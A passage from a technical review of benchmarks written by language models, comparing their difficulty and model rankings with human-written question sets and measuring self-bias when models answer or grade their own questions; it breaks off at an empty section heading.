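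Such judgements are not very stable. Of the 31 generated CondaQA questions, the paper's own judge accepted 24 and the participants accepted 20, but only 15 were accepted by both. At those rates, about 15.5 would be expected by chance. Agreement on DROP was better.

The preference study supports the conclusion that researchers who check questions against the guidelines will not notice that the generated ones are worse. Gill and colleagues go further and suggest that researchers who inspect the data may not notice the difference in difficulty. This is untested, because nobody asked the participants which question looked harder.

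### Scores on the two versions

The table gives the average of five runs for each model. DROP scores give partial credit for answers that share words with the key.

| Model | DROP, human | DROP, generated | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | CondaQA full bundles, human | CondaQA full bundles, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75.2 | 92.7 | 68.5 | 83.4 | 40.5 | 47.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 73.2 | 90.3 | 67.5 | 80.3 | 41.9 | 44.1 |
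| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.9 | 90.9 | 70.2 | 81.7 | 54.0 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4o | 62.8 | 83.9 | 70.5 | 78.3 | 32.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 61.7 | 83.0 | 73.9 | 79.7 | 40.5 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.1 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 78.3 | 40.9 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.8 | 75.1 | 81.4 | 81.4 | 53.0 | 40.9 |

On DROP, every model scores 17 to 22 points higher on the generated questions. In log-odds, the gaps range from about 1.0 to 1.4, compared with a maximum of 0.93 in Quantum-Audit. Bundle consistency on DROP also rises for every model, with o3-mini going from 57.2% to 80.8%.

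The results on CondaQA are less uniform. Llama-3.3-70B answers 48 of 59 questions correctly on each version. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Flash also get fewer of the generated bundles entirely right, mainly because they do badly on the generated affirmative edits. Gill and colleagues found no pattern in the logs that would explain this.

The samples are small. With 59 questions on each side, the 95% margin on one model's CondaQA gap is about 15 points either way if the questions are treated as independent draws, and no model's gap exceeds that. The paper reports significance tests but describes them as accounting for variation between runs. Running the same 59 questions five times shows how much a model's results vary from run to run, but not how they would differ with another 59 questions. The seven models are not seven independent confirmations either, since they all answered the same questions.

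The same caution applies to the finding that generated questions change the ranking of models on CondaQA. o3-mini rises from sixth place to first, and the rank correlation between the two versions is about −0.2. By full-bundle consistency the order is almost exactly reversed: Gemini moves from first to last and GPT-4o from last to first. But on the generated set, only three questions separate the most accurate model from the least accurate, and only five bundles separate the most consistent from the least. On DROP, where the models differ much more, the order stays the same except that Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash swap places. Quantum-Audit's near-perfect rank agreement also came from models of very different strength. Generated questions probably preserve large differences between models but may well reorder models that are close.

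### Is the human-written DROP sample unusually hard?

GPT-4o's score of 62.8 on the human-written DROP questions is surprisingly low. Gill and colleagues checked their scoring by running GPT-4o on 1,000 ordinary DROP questions, and it scored 83.1. It scored 83.9 on the generated questions, so the gap for this model nearly disappears when ordinary DROP is the baseline.

The low score comes from how the team chose the sample. To compare bundles, it needed human questions that already had an edited version with an extra step, so it used the ones Gardner and colleagues had picked for that purpose. Scores from two other models are consistent with this. On the original questions behind the whole DROP contrast set, o3-mini scores 84.3 and Llama-3.3-70B scores 70.9. Compared with those scores, the generated questions are easier by 8 and 4 points, whereas the differences in the main table are 17.5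 and 22.

This doesn't settle the matter, because the larger samples use other passages. The gap of about 20 points on matching passages is real if the passages in the small sample are unusually difficult, but most of it is an accident of sampling if the passages are ordinary and the questions picked from them are unusually hard. Running the models on all the human-written questions about the same passages would show which is the case, since passages in DROP's test set have about 16 such questions each. Until someone does this, CondaQA is the better evidence, because its scores on the small sample are close to those on the full development set (68.5 and 72.4 for o3-mini, 81.4 and 78.8 for Llama).

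The DROP comparison also mixes authorship with filtering. Dua and colleagues intended DROP's original filter to teach workers to avoid easy questions, while Gill and colleagues screened their generated questions for validity, not difficulty. The filter probably matters little here, since the 1,000 ordinary questions also passed it and were no harder for GPT-4o than the generated ones. BiDAF, the model used in the filter, is too weak for its failures to reveal much about current models.

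With a stronger filter model, the effect could be large. Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the writing process because questions selected because a model gets them wrong tend to reflect that model's weaknesses. Filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose that 3 in 100 draft questions have a wrong key, and that the filter model correctly answers half of the others. The filter then removes about 48 sound questions and keeps all three faulty ones. The share of wrong keys nearly doubles, to about 6%, which explains part of the filtered set's added difficulty.

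### Why generated questions might be easier

Gill and colleagues think the generated items are simpler because they follow the guidelines more closely, whereas the human writers read the definitions loosely and added touches of their own. They did not test this explanation. They also say their prompts may be responsible, since breaking the task into steps and checking each one may have favored valid questions over hard ones.

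In some of the published examples, the human-written question takes more reasoning than the generated one. For a passage about a football game, the human-written question is how much longer the last touchdown was than the first, so the reader has to find both and subtract. GPT-4 Turbo's question is how many touchdowns a certain player scored, and the passage describes one of them as that player's second of the game. In another pair, the generated question takes more reasoning because it requires the difference between two field goals, while the human-written one only requires comparing field goals to find the longest. Gardner and colleagues also found shortcuts in the human-written questions. The most common answer to DROP questions that begin with "How many" is 2, and questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the paragraph.

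The clearest difference on CondaQA is length, with human questions averaging 27 words and generated ones 18. For a passage about manatees, which lack several kinds of teeth, a worker asked whether a skull with premolars could belong to an adult manatee, and GPT-4 Turbo asked much the same about a loose canine tooth. Other human questions are far more elaborate, such as one about a dispute over Edison's patent that brings in Newton and Leibniz's independent discovery of calculus. Ravichander and colleagues found that one of the models they tested did worse as questions got longer, while people could still answer the long ones reliably. Bonuses for creativity may therefore have made questions harder as much through convoluted sentences as through negation. The difficulty from convoluted sentences is construct-irrelevant unless the benchmark's designers want to test them.

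The answers were also checked differently. The human-written questions needed agreement from at least four of five annotators, and the generated ones from at least two of three. If annotators picked at random among "yes", "no" and "don't know", two of three would agree 78% of the time, but four of five only 14% of the time. The generated set therefore probably has more doubtful answer keys, which would lower scores on it and hide part of the gap. However, Ravichander and colleagues noticed that requiring agreement left few questions with the answer "don't know", so they put some back by hand. Gill and colleagues describe no such step. If their generated set has fewer of these questions, that alone may make it easier, at least for models that tend not to answer "don't know" when the passage doesn't settle the question.

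Self-bias is a poor explanation for the gap. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions, but its own gap is close to the average on DROP (21 points, against an average of 20) and below it on CondaQA (6 points, against an average of 9).

### From reading tests to knowledge benchmarks

The passage supplies nearly all the facts in both tests, so rare facts can hardly explain the gap. Neither test has multiple-choice distractors, so weak ones can't explain it either. Weak distractors best explained Quantum-Audit's numbers, but the CondaQA result suggests that generated questions can be easier even without them. The size of the CondaQA gap doesn't carry over to a closed-book test of quantum computing, though, where an expert can also make a question hard by choosing an obscure fact.

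The human writers were crowdworkers, and specialists might do better or worse. Specialists know which mistakes people in their field make, but they may have less time and patience than a crowdworker who receives seven months of coaching and a bonus for ingenuity. The DROP edits are slight evidence that expertise matters. When Gardner and colleagues edited the crowdworkers' questions and passages, the score of a leading model of the time fell from 79.9 to 54.2. But they made those edits specifically to remove shortcuts, which few experts do when they write an ordinary exam question.

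GPT-4 Turbo is also an old generator, from April 2024, and no one seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer one. The closest work is *CHIMERA* (2026), which compares mathematics and physics problems written by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro with human-written ones from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many disciplines. Two language models ranked the problems without being told their source, and on average rated the generated ones higher for quality. This resembles the preference study, with models in place of researchers, and does not show which problems are harder to solve.

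Newer models may be able to write harder questions, and some generated sets have been harder than the human-written originals. But asking a model for a hard question may not be enough to get one. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) had language models predict the difficulty of items from a large reading and writing test. All of them had trouble identifying the hard items, and GPT-5.4 tended to rate items as easier than they were. A designer who wants hard questions from such a model would still have to try them on test-takers.

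## Existing question sets regenerated from documents

Several teams have rebuilt existing benchmarks by having a language model write new questions from documents on the same subjects. Some of the new sets were harder than the originals. As with DROP and CondaQA, rankings on the new and original sets mostly match when the models differ widely in strength, and match less when the models are close. In a comparison of models that answer from company documents, the rankings showed little agreement.

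### Seven MMLU subjects from a few Wikipedia pages

MMLU, published in 2020, is a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 school, university and professional subjects. *YourBench* (2025) describes open-source software that writes benchmarks from documents. Its developers tested it by regenerating seven MMLU subjects from only a few Wikipedia pages on each: anatomy, astronomy, international law, nutrition, social science, virology and world religions.

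The software first converts the documents to plain text, splits the text into chunks and has a language model summarise each document. A model then receives a chunk together with the summary, which provides context from the rest of the document. It writes questions and answers, and cites the words in the chunk that support each answer. For questions that combine facts from different places, it receives several chunks. Finally, the software discards questions whose citations do not match the source and removes near-duplicates. The process does not require human review. When human annotators examined a sample of YourBench questions, they judged about 85% of them valid.

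Eight models answered both the original and the new questions. Their average scores across the seven subjects were lower on the new questions, but their ranking was the same (rank correlation 1.00).

The new questions were easier than the originals in virology, nutrition and anatomy, and most of the overall drop in scores comes from social science and world religions. Faulty new questions may also account for some of the drop. In a four-option set, a 15% fault rate would lower a score of 80% to about 72%. The original questions may contain errors too, which would make their replacements look easier.

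The perfect rank correlation applies only to the averages. When the developers treated each model's score in each subject as a separate data point, 56 in all, the rank correlation was 0.30. That figure is hard to interpret because it reflects changes in subject difficulty as well as changes in model order. If the new anatomy questions are easier than the old ones and the new religion questions are harder, the correlation falls even if the models keep their order within each subject. Someone building a benchmark for one specialist field would need the rank correlation within a single subject, which neither figure provides. Even the order of the averages needs some caution, because several of the printed averages do not match the subject scores in their rows.

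### Order and level

Models can rank in the same order on two question sets but have different scores on each. In this invented example, three models answer a human-written set and two generated sets.

| | Human-written set | Generated set A | Generated set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80% | 92% | 70% |
| Model Y | 70% | 86% | 80% |
| Model Z | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Average | 70% | 86% | 70% |
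| Rank correlation with the human-written set | – | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Set A ranks the models in the same order as the human-written set but gives different scores. A buyer who only wants the best model would choose X with either set. A hospital that requires at least 85% would accept X and Y based on set A, but neither based on the human-written set. Set B matches the human-written set's average score but would lead the buyer to choose Y.

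Many studies report a Pearson correlation, which measures how close the paired scores come to a straight line, but it does not measure whether the scores are at the same level either. Set A's Pearson correlation with the human-written set is also 1.00, because every 10-point difference between models shrinks to 6 points. Comparing levels requires the scores themselves. The generated questions lowered the average score in YourBench's MMLU test, while the generated half of Quantum-Audit raised it by about 14 points, even though both had nearly perfect rank agreement with the experts' or examiners' questions.

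### Why widely spaced models agree easily

YourBench's perfect correlation is unlikely to be luck, since eight models can finish in 40,320 different orders. The two question sets clearly measure something in common, but it may be only the models' general ability, as with Quantum-Audit's correlation of 0.99.

Suppose two models would score 60% and 50% on an unlimited supply of questions, and both are tested on two sets of 500 questions from that supply. If the models' errors are independent, the two sets will rank the models differently about once in 700 times. If the models would score 60% and 59%, the rankings will differ 47% of the time. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that work on data tables, derives a general version of this result. As two benchmarks grow, the disagreement between their rankings shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends only on the pair of models hardest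 to tell apart.

On YourBench's generated questions, the models in second, third and fourth place are within 0.6 points of each other. Establishing such a small difference would take tens of thousands of questions. If the three models were tied, their order would still match the original one time in six by chance. The agreement on the other places is more reliable but less informative.

Eight models is also a small sample. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites a recommendation to use at least ten when comparing benchmarks, because results from smaller groups depend heavily on which models are included. It gives a standard error of about 0.27 for the rank correlation between two unrelated rankings of fifteen models. The same formula, 1/√(n − 1) for n models, gives 0.38 for eight models and 0.45 for six.

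Adding more models does not help if they are spread even further apart. Let s be the standard deviation of the models' true scores. Let e be the standard deviation of whatever else moves a model's score on one set but not on the other, such as luck or a topic that only one set covers. If these disturbances are independent and equally large in both sets, the expected Pearson correlation is

s² / (s² + e²).

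With s = 20 points and e = 4 points, the correlation is 400/416, or 0.96. If the same two sets are used to compare only leading models, with s = 3 points, the correlation falls to 9/25, or 0.36. It falls because the models are closer together, not because the questions are worse. This may explain why the ranking changed on CondaQA, where the seven models had similar scores. The formula also explains why YourBench's averages agree so well, since averaging over seven subjects divides independent disturbances by √7, or about 2.6.

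The two largest comparisons both report high correlations. A later version of the YourBench paper, *Yourbench* (Shashidhar, Fourrier and colleagues, 2025), regenerates MMLU-Pro and compares 86 models, with Pearson correlations of 0.91 to 0.99. The generated sets are large enough that luck in the choice of questions matters little. OpenEvals' *Your Bench* page lists 1,830 items for biology and 805 for chemistry in the sets written by OpenAI's o4-mini. But the 86 models range from 400 million to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* reports a Pearson correlation of 0.969 with MMLU-Pro over 21 models for a benchmark written by a different system, BenchMaker. Both results are good evidence that generated questions can separate strong models from weak ones. Correlations for the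 ten best models alone would be more useful to anyone choosing among them.

A generated question set's correlation with the human-written set it replaces can be compared with the correlations between existing benchmarks. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* page gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. A generated set that reaches 0.75 therefore tracks the original about as closely as a different benchmark typically would.

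Even higher agreement doesn't prove that two sets measure the same construct. *Benchmark^2* (2026) finds a Kendall correlation of 0.80 between IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise formatting instructions, and EQ-Bench, which tests how well they understand emotions. Kendall correlation is the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so 0.80 means that the two tests rank nine out of ten pairs in the same order.

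### A correlation of 0.99 over six models

*From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız, 2025) turns research papers into sentences for a model to complete, rather than questions. This method has the highest correlation with expert material. The software extracts about 300 keywords for a field from the abstracts of papers, such as "reinforcement learning" in artificial intelligence. It then finds sentences in the full papers that are close in meaning to each keyword, and collects the technical terms typical of those sentences. Then it cuts a sentence off just before one of these terms. For example, one sentence about neural networks stops partway through describing gradient descent, and the missing word is "backpropagation".

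The score depends on how high the missing term ranks among the model's predictions for what comes next. A model that ranks it first scores better than one that ranks it fortieth, even if neither is certain of it. The team averages these ranks after dropping the highest 20% and the lowest 20%.

The comparison set has 281 sentence completions taken by hand from the textbook *Understanding Deep Learning*. Results on the two sets had a Pearson correlation of 0.99 across six small base models, which were trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote a set, with 50 completions for each of 20 keywords, and results on it correlated at 0.91 with those on the textbook set.

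With only six models, the correlations are imprecise. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval around 0.91 runs from 0.38 to 0.99, and the interval around 0.99 starts at 0.91. The team says its own method agrees more strongly with the textbook than Claude's set does, but six models are too few to establish that. The team compared against the textbook only in artificial intelligence. In the other three fields (social physics, population biology and economics), it used Claude's completions as the reference.

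The generated and textbook sets also share a format and scoring method, which helps their rankings agree. Format affects rankings a good deal. When Sharma and colleagues moved the correct answers in MMLU to different letters, the order of the models changed, even though the questions and wrong options stayed the same. A generated multiple-choice set is therefore unlikely to reproduce the ranking from a human-written set more closely than the human-written set reproduces its own ranking after its answers are reordered.

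### How much depends on the question writer

A single correlation for "generated questions" hides large differences between the models that write them. *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) used thirteen models, from ones with 3 billion parameters to GPT-4.1, as both question writers and test-takers. It started from twelve existing question sets, most of which pair human-written questions with a source passage, and sampled 100 passages from each. For each passage, the writer model listed topics that would make difficult questions for an expert, then wrote a question, an answer and a justification for each topic.

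The comparison set is partly model-written. Many of the original questions made no sense without their passage, such as one that asks on what day "the game" was played, and most had no wrong options. So a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, reworded the questions in eleven of the twelve sets and added wrong options where they were missing. In most cases, models therefore wrote the wrong options for both the original and the regenerated questions, which removes one of the main differences that may separate the two halves of Quantum-Audit. The results barely changed when two other models did the rewording.

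The table gives the correlations between generated and human-derived questions for some of the writers. The first row is for a mixture of questions from five of them.

| Question writer | Rank correlation, multiple choice | Rank correlation, open-ended | Pearson correlation, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models combined | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
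| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Phi-4 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

The rank correlations compare each model's average over all the sets, while the Pearson correlation uses its score on each set separately. The rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two places and n is the number of models. The published figures imply that a model typically moves 1.6 places out of thirteen between the human-derived and the combined generated questions in multiple-choice form, and 3.3 places in open-ended form. The format therefore makes a large difference, at least for rankings, although Majurski and Matuszek write that none of their findings depends on it. The open-ended rank correlation of 0.61 is below the median for unrelated benchmarks in Epoch AI's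 comparison.

The strongest model does not necessarily write the best questions. GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions so easy that every model scored close to 100%, which makes the models hard to tell apart. The paper attributes much of this to the length of the questions. The models writing them were told to include everything needed to understand a question without its passage, and some included so much that they made the answer easier to find. One generated question about a French fortress in the 1750s repeats nearly the whole source sentence, including the fortress's location and strategic purpose, and asks only for the year. On the human-written CondaQA questions, however, one model scored lower on longer questions. The effect of length evidently depends on whether the extra words add clues or complications.

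The multiple-choice correlation of 0.91 between the generated and human-written sets need not mean that they test the same knowledge. In the same paper, Majurski and Matuszek generated one set of questions from a review of robotic prosthetic hands and another from a survey on benchmark contamination in AI. The model rankings on these two sets had a rank correlation of 0.91 in multiple-choice form and 0.97 in open-ended form, although the topics are largely unrelated. The paper attributes this agreement to overall model capability.

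Majurski and Matuszek came closest to specialist knowledge when they regenerated six MMLU-Pro subjects from free online textbooks, using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to write the questions. The rank correlation with the original was 0.83 and the Pearson correlation 0.78, which is respectable given that nobody matched the textbooks' topics to those in MMLU-Pro. They also checked 120 of the questions by hand and found 111 fully correct, including all 20 in biology. One of the faulty mathematics questions asks for an equation whose only apparent solution is not allowed, and the answer key gives one such equation although there are infinitely many. Majurski and Matuszek do not yet recommend the method for testing the most capable models.

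### Users' vague questions and GPT-4o's specific ones

Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to answer questions from their own documents. A RAG system searches the documents for relevant chunks and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested whether generated questions rank these systems the same way human questions do. It used two public question sets and two from the software company Pega, which contained questions real users had asked an internal assistant. For each of the four sets, GPT-4o wrote 100 new questions from the same documents.

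In the first experiment, the four systems used the same language model but retrieved different amounts of text. One passed on a single chunk, another up to five, a third up to ten, and the fourth always ten, however poorly they matched the question. The systems ranked mostly the same on human and generated questions. The average Kendall correlation between the rankings was 0.84 when answers were scored with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference answer, and 0.67 with two other similarity measures. Four systems make only six pairs, so 0.67 means the rankings agreed on five of them. Agreement was also fairly easy to reach, because retrieving more text tended to give better answers on both kinds of question.

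The second experiment kept the search settings fixed and compared five language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model. This time the rankings often differed, and for some combinations of question set and measure the correlation was negative. This is the more worrying result for benchmark designers, because most benchmarks are meant for choosing between models. But with five models and about 100 questions per set, some of the disagreement will be due to chance, and the researchers ran no significance tests because there were so few systems.

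The human questions are less specific than the generated ones. One asks how many state parks there are in Virginia, which leaves the model to decide what the person wants to know, and the reference answer gives six for 1936 and 38 for 2016. A generated question asks which award a named actor won at a named film festival in 2009, which has one short answer. Pega's users were often vague too, as people tend to be when they don't know a product well.

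Specific questions also make the search easier. The top-ranked chunk was usually enough to answer the generated questions, but on most of the human question sets, the system that received only one chunk did clearly worse. This is probably because a question written from one passage contains that passage's terms, so the search ranks the passage first. All the systems scored higher on the generated questions.

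Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that vague questions allow more kinds of answer, so a model's style affects its score more. This would explain why the rankings held when one model wrote all the answers but not when five different models did. The scoring may have added to the effect. The systems were told to decline a question if the retrieved text did not answer it, and a declined question scored zero. Models that decline readily would therefore lose more on vague questions than on specific ones. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage on the questions it wrote.

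The human sets are again partly model-written, since for at least one of the two Pega sets the assistant drafted the reference answers and an expert corrected them. The users were also asking for help rather than writing a test. Specialists who write benchmark items usually try to be precise, so their questions may be closer to GPT-4o's than to those of Pega's users. Multiple choice would also remove most of the influence of answer style. The failure in the second experiment is therefore a warning mainly for benchmarks that have free-form answers or are meant to predict how well a model will serve real users.

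### Five questions from hyena biologists

Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, provide a small example of experts' questions revealing differences between models that had seemed similar. They tested how well 14 language models translate ordinary questions into queries for a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relationships between them, with up to two corrections from a person after the first attempt.

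The researchers designed nine questions themselves for a graph of mathematical software, its authors and related publications. One asks which ten authors created the most software packages. Thirteen of the 14 models solved between seven and nine of the nine questions, and the other solved five. Biologists who study spotted hyenas in Tanzania supplied five questions for a hyena graph before it existed. These were the kind of questions they routinely have to answer. Two models solved all five, and six solved none. Google's Gemma 3 27B solved eight of the nine software questions but none of the hyena questions.

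The hyena questions depend on concepts that biologists take for granted. One question is what proportion of cubs had philopatric fathers, meaning males that stayed in the clan they were born in. A model's first query compared each father's birth clan with his current one, so it wrongly included males that had left and later come back.

Unlike the other comparisons, this one uses two sets of questions that were both designed by people, so it provides no direct evidence about generated ones. The sets also differ in graph and subject as well as authorship, and models may find the hyena graph harder. With only five questions, a model that solves none of them could still have a true success rate of about 43%, by the paper's 95% interval. All five concern fathers and their cubs, so a single misunderstanding of the graph could cause several wrong answers.

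Pusch and colleagues' figures suggest that the designed questions alone could reveal differences between the models, contrary to their conclusion that these would have stayed hidden without the hyena questions. Every model solved the same four of the nine designed questions, so only the other five helped to rank the models, and the corrections evened out the scores further. On the first attempt, the models solved between three and eight. These first-attempt scores have a rank correlation of about 0.82 with the hyena results, compared with only about 0.50 for the final scores. The four models that solved no more than four designed questions at the first attempt, including Gemma, all scored zero on the hyena questions.

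## Models tested on questions they wrote

Language models that draft benchmark questions often also take the finished test, so their scores may include self-bias, an advantage on their own questions. Wrong answer keys seem to be the main cause, because a model that makes a mistake when writing a key tends to repeat it when answering. The few direct tests on knowledge questions drawn from documents have found little or no self-bias.

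### Measuring self-bias

A high score on its own questions doesn't prove that a model has an advantage, since the questions may be easy for everyone. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore compare each model with a group of reference models. Let R(M | g) be the accuracy of model M on a benchmark whose questions and answer keys come from g, and let A(g) be the reference models' average accuracy on it. The self-bias of M is

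B(M) = R(M | M) / A(M) − R(M | human) / A(human).

The two ratios compare M with the group, one on M's own questions and the other on human-written ones. A self-bias of zero means that M does equally well relative to the group on both sets. In this invented example, the self-bias is 1.15 − 1.05, or 0.10.

| | Model M | Reference average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written benchmark | 63% | 60% | 1.05 |
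| M's own benchmark | 80.5% | 70% | 1.15 |

M scores 17.5 points higher on its own benchmark. If its lead over the group had stayed at 5%, it would have scored 73.5%, so self-bias accounts for 7 of those points. The formula excludes the other 10.5, which come from easier questions that help every model.

Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write questions to match two human-written benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU-Pro. The models worked from a description of the task, without source documents. Self-bias averaged 0.103 for mathematics and 0.058 for MMLU-Pro. If the group averages 70%, a self-bias of 0.058 equals about 4 percentage points.

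The figures for individual models are less reliable than these averages. Some models did relatively badly on nearly every generated benchmark, probably because they had seen the human-written one in training, which inflated their scores on it. A statistical check found signs of this in two of the seven models for MATH and four for MMLU-Pro. This does not affect the averages, because the same seven models served as the reference group, so their ratios on the human-written benchmark must average exactly 1 however many of them had seen it.

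But the averages can also be misleading if strong models write harder tests than weak ones. Suppose a strong model scores 60% on its own hard test and a weak model scores 40%, while on the weak model's easy test they score 95% and 85%. Their ratios on their own tests are 1.20 and 0.94, so the average self-bias is 0.07, although neither model gained anything from writing its own test. This effect could account for part of the published averages.

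### Wrong answer keys

Yuan and colleagues looked for three causes of self-bias by changing one part of the benchmark at a time.

| Possible cause | How they tested it | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar style | The model rewords human questions; the human keys stay | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Favourable topics | The model writes the questions; o3-mini rewords and answers them | 0.025 | 0.008 |
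| Wrong keys | The model writes new keys for human questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Total self-bias | | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The three effects overlap, so they add up to more than the total. Wrong answer keys have by far the largest effect. Differences in difficulty affect this test less because the questions stay the same.

Suppose a model picks A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. If it writes the answer key in the same way, its later answer will match the key 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that picks A 30% of the time and B 70% of the time will match that key only 42% of the time. The appendix proves that, on average, models in a group agree with their own keys at least as often as with keys from the whole group.

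This should be less of a problem for model-extracted items, because a model that drafts a question from a research paper can copy the answer from the paper. The models in this experiment had to work out the answers themselves, and o3-mini judged about 12% of the answer keys in the generated mathematics benchmarks to be wrong. An extraction pipeline with good source checks should produce fewer wrong keys, though a model can still misread its source.

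The proposed correction, Silencer, has several generators pool their lists of topics, reword each other's questions, and look at each other's answers before finalizing the answer keys. Silencer then combines the questions into one benchmark and gives each generator a weight. A generator gets more weight if its questions rank the models in much the same order as the combined benchmark does, and the software recalculates the weights until they stop changing.

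Across three kinds of task and two ways of generating questions, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the average Pearson correlation with the human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. On MMLU-Pro, pooling, rewording and answer-key checking reduced self-bias from 0.080 to 0.052. Mixing the generators' questions in equal shares lowered it to 0.008, and applying the weights lowered it further to 0.001.

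Most of the improvement therefore comes from simply mixing the questions, and much of that effect arises because each model's own questions become only part of the test. Mixing also leaves most of the wrong answer keys in place. After all the corrections, o3-mini still marked about 11% of the mathematics keys as wrong, so a benchmark can be nearly free of self-bias and still contain many errors.

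### Writing the test and grading it

Free-form answers create another risk, because the model that wrote the test may also grade it. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and ETH Zurich, separated the two roles using machine translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, and all three translated every text into English.

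The team measured self-bias by comparing average ranks, where 1 is best. Gemini's translations averaged 1.22 on tests that Gemini wrote and graded, and 1.48 on the other two models' tests. The difference, −0.26, is Gemini's self-bias, and a more negative number means stronger favouritism. To measure the effect of writing alone, the team replaced the model's grades with scores from MetricX-QE, a separate translation-scoring system. To measure the effect of grading alone, they had the models grade translations of human-written texts.

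| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Grades the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Does both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

When a model both wrote and graded the test, it ranked itself first, so each of the three benchmarks had a different top translator. Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and grading compound. Models did show more bias when doing both than when only writing, but only Claude showed more than when only grading. The second comparison is rough because the grading-only figures come from different texts.

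Grading bias also varies between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found little or no favouritism in most of the judges it tested, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers on faithfulness to the source.

Xu and colleagues trace the writing bias to repetitive text. In languages where a model is weak, it reuses a few phrases, which it then handles better than other models do. In Aymara and Bemba, 22% of Gemini's texts contained repetitive loops. One Aymara text about mobile phones repeats a single word dozens of times, and Gemini still turned it into a clean English paragraph.

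The team then compared each model's 50 most repetitive texts with its 50 most varied ones. With MetricX-QE as the grader, self-bias shrank from −0.24 on the repetitive texts to −0.17 on the varied ones for Gemini, from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1, and from −0.21 to +0.05 for Claude. Claude's reduction is the largest by these figures, although the paper calls it the more modest one. When the models also did the grading, Gemini's self-bias shrank from −0.40 to −0.25, Claude's shrank much less than it had with MetricX-QE, and GPT-4.1's barely changed.

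Only part of this applies to multiple-choice knowledge questions. A computer can mark them by comparing letters, which removes the grading bias, but mistakes in an answer key can still favour the model that wrote it. Most specialist benchmarks are also in English, in which models write more varied text. When the three models translated from English instead, self-bias stayed between −0.15 and 0.15. On English and Korean chatbot questions, it was close to zero for Gemini and Claude and about −0.2 for GPT-4.1. A model might still use stock phrases when writing in English on a specialism about which it has little knowledge, but nobody seems to have tested this.

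### Self-bias on knowledge questions

The most relevant test comes from *IndustrialKnowEval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 43,282 items on industries such as metallurgy and rail transport. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus wrote all the items from papers, standards and textbooks. To check for self-bias, the team had Claude Opus 5.5 write three new items from each of 100 of the source texts, with the same instructions. Twelve models answered both versions.

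The two Qwen models scored 2.2 points lower on the Qwen-written items than on the Claude-written ones, and the other ten models scored 0.5 points higher. The apparent self-bias is therefore −2.6 points, with a 95% interval from −6.4 to +1.1, so a large advantage for Qwen is unlikely. Only two Qwen models and no Claude models were tested, so the result is weak evidence about other families. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.79, and most changes in rank were in the middle, where scores were close.

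*Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) had three models from different developers write 560 questions each. After adjusting for question difficulty and model strength, it found no significant advantage for any model family on its own questions.

Without such adjustments, self-bias is easy to misread. In *MultivationBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about people's motives, models from the generators' families scored 5.9 points higher than the rest. Their lead was no larger on the model-generated tasks, so they were probably just stronger models. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests models on tasks that require software tools, simply subtracts each model's score on other families' tasks from its score on its own family's. The differences average only 0.5 points, but they range from −19 to +28. A model's difference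 rises if its own family's tasks are easy and falls if they are hard, whether or not the model is self-biased.

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same kind of subtraction in a larger experiment. Models wrote and answered about 15,000 usable questions on computer science, mathematics, medicine and inferring other people's mental states. The paper describes the family effects as typically modest and not always positive.

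### Model judges of generated questions

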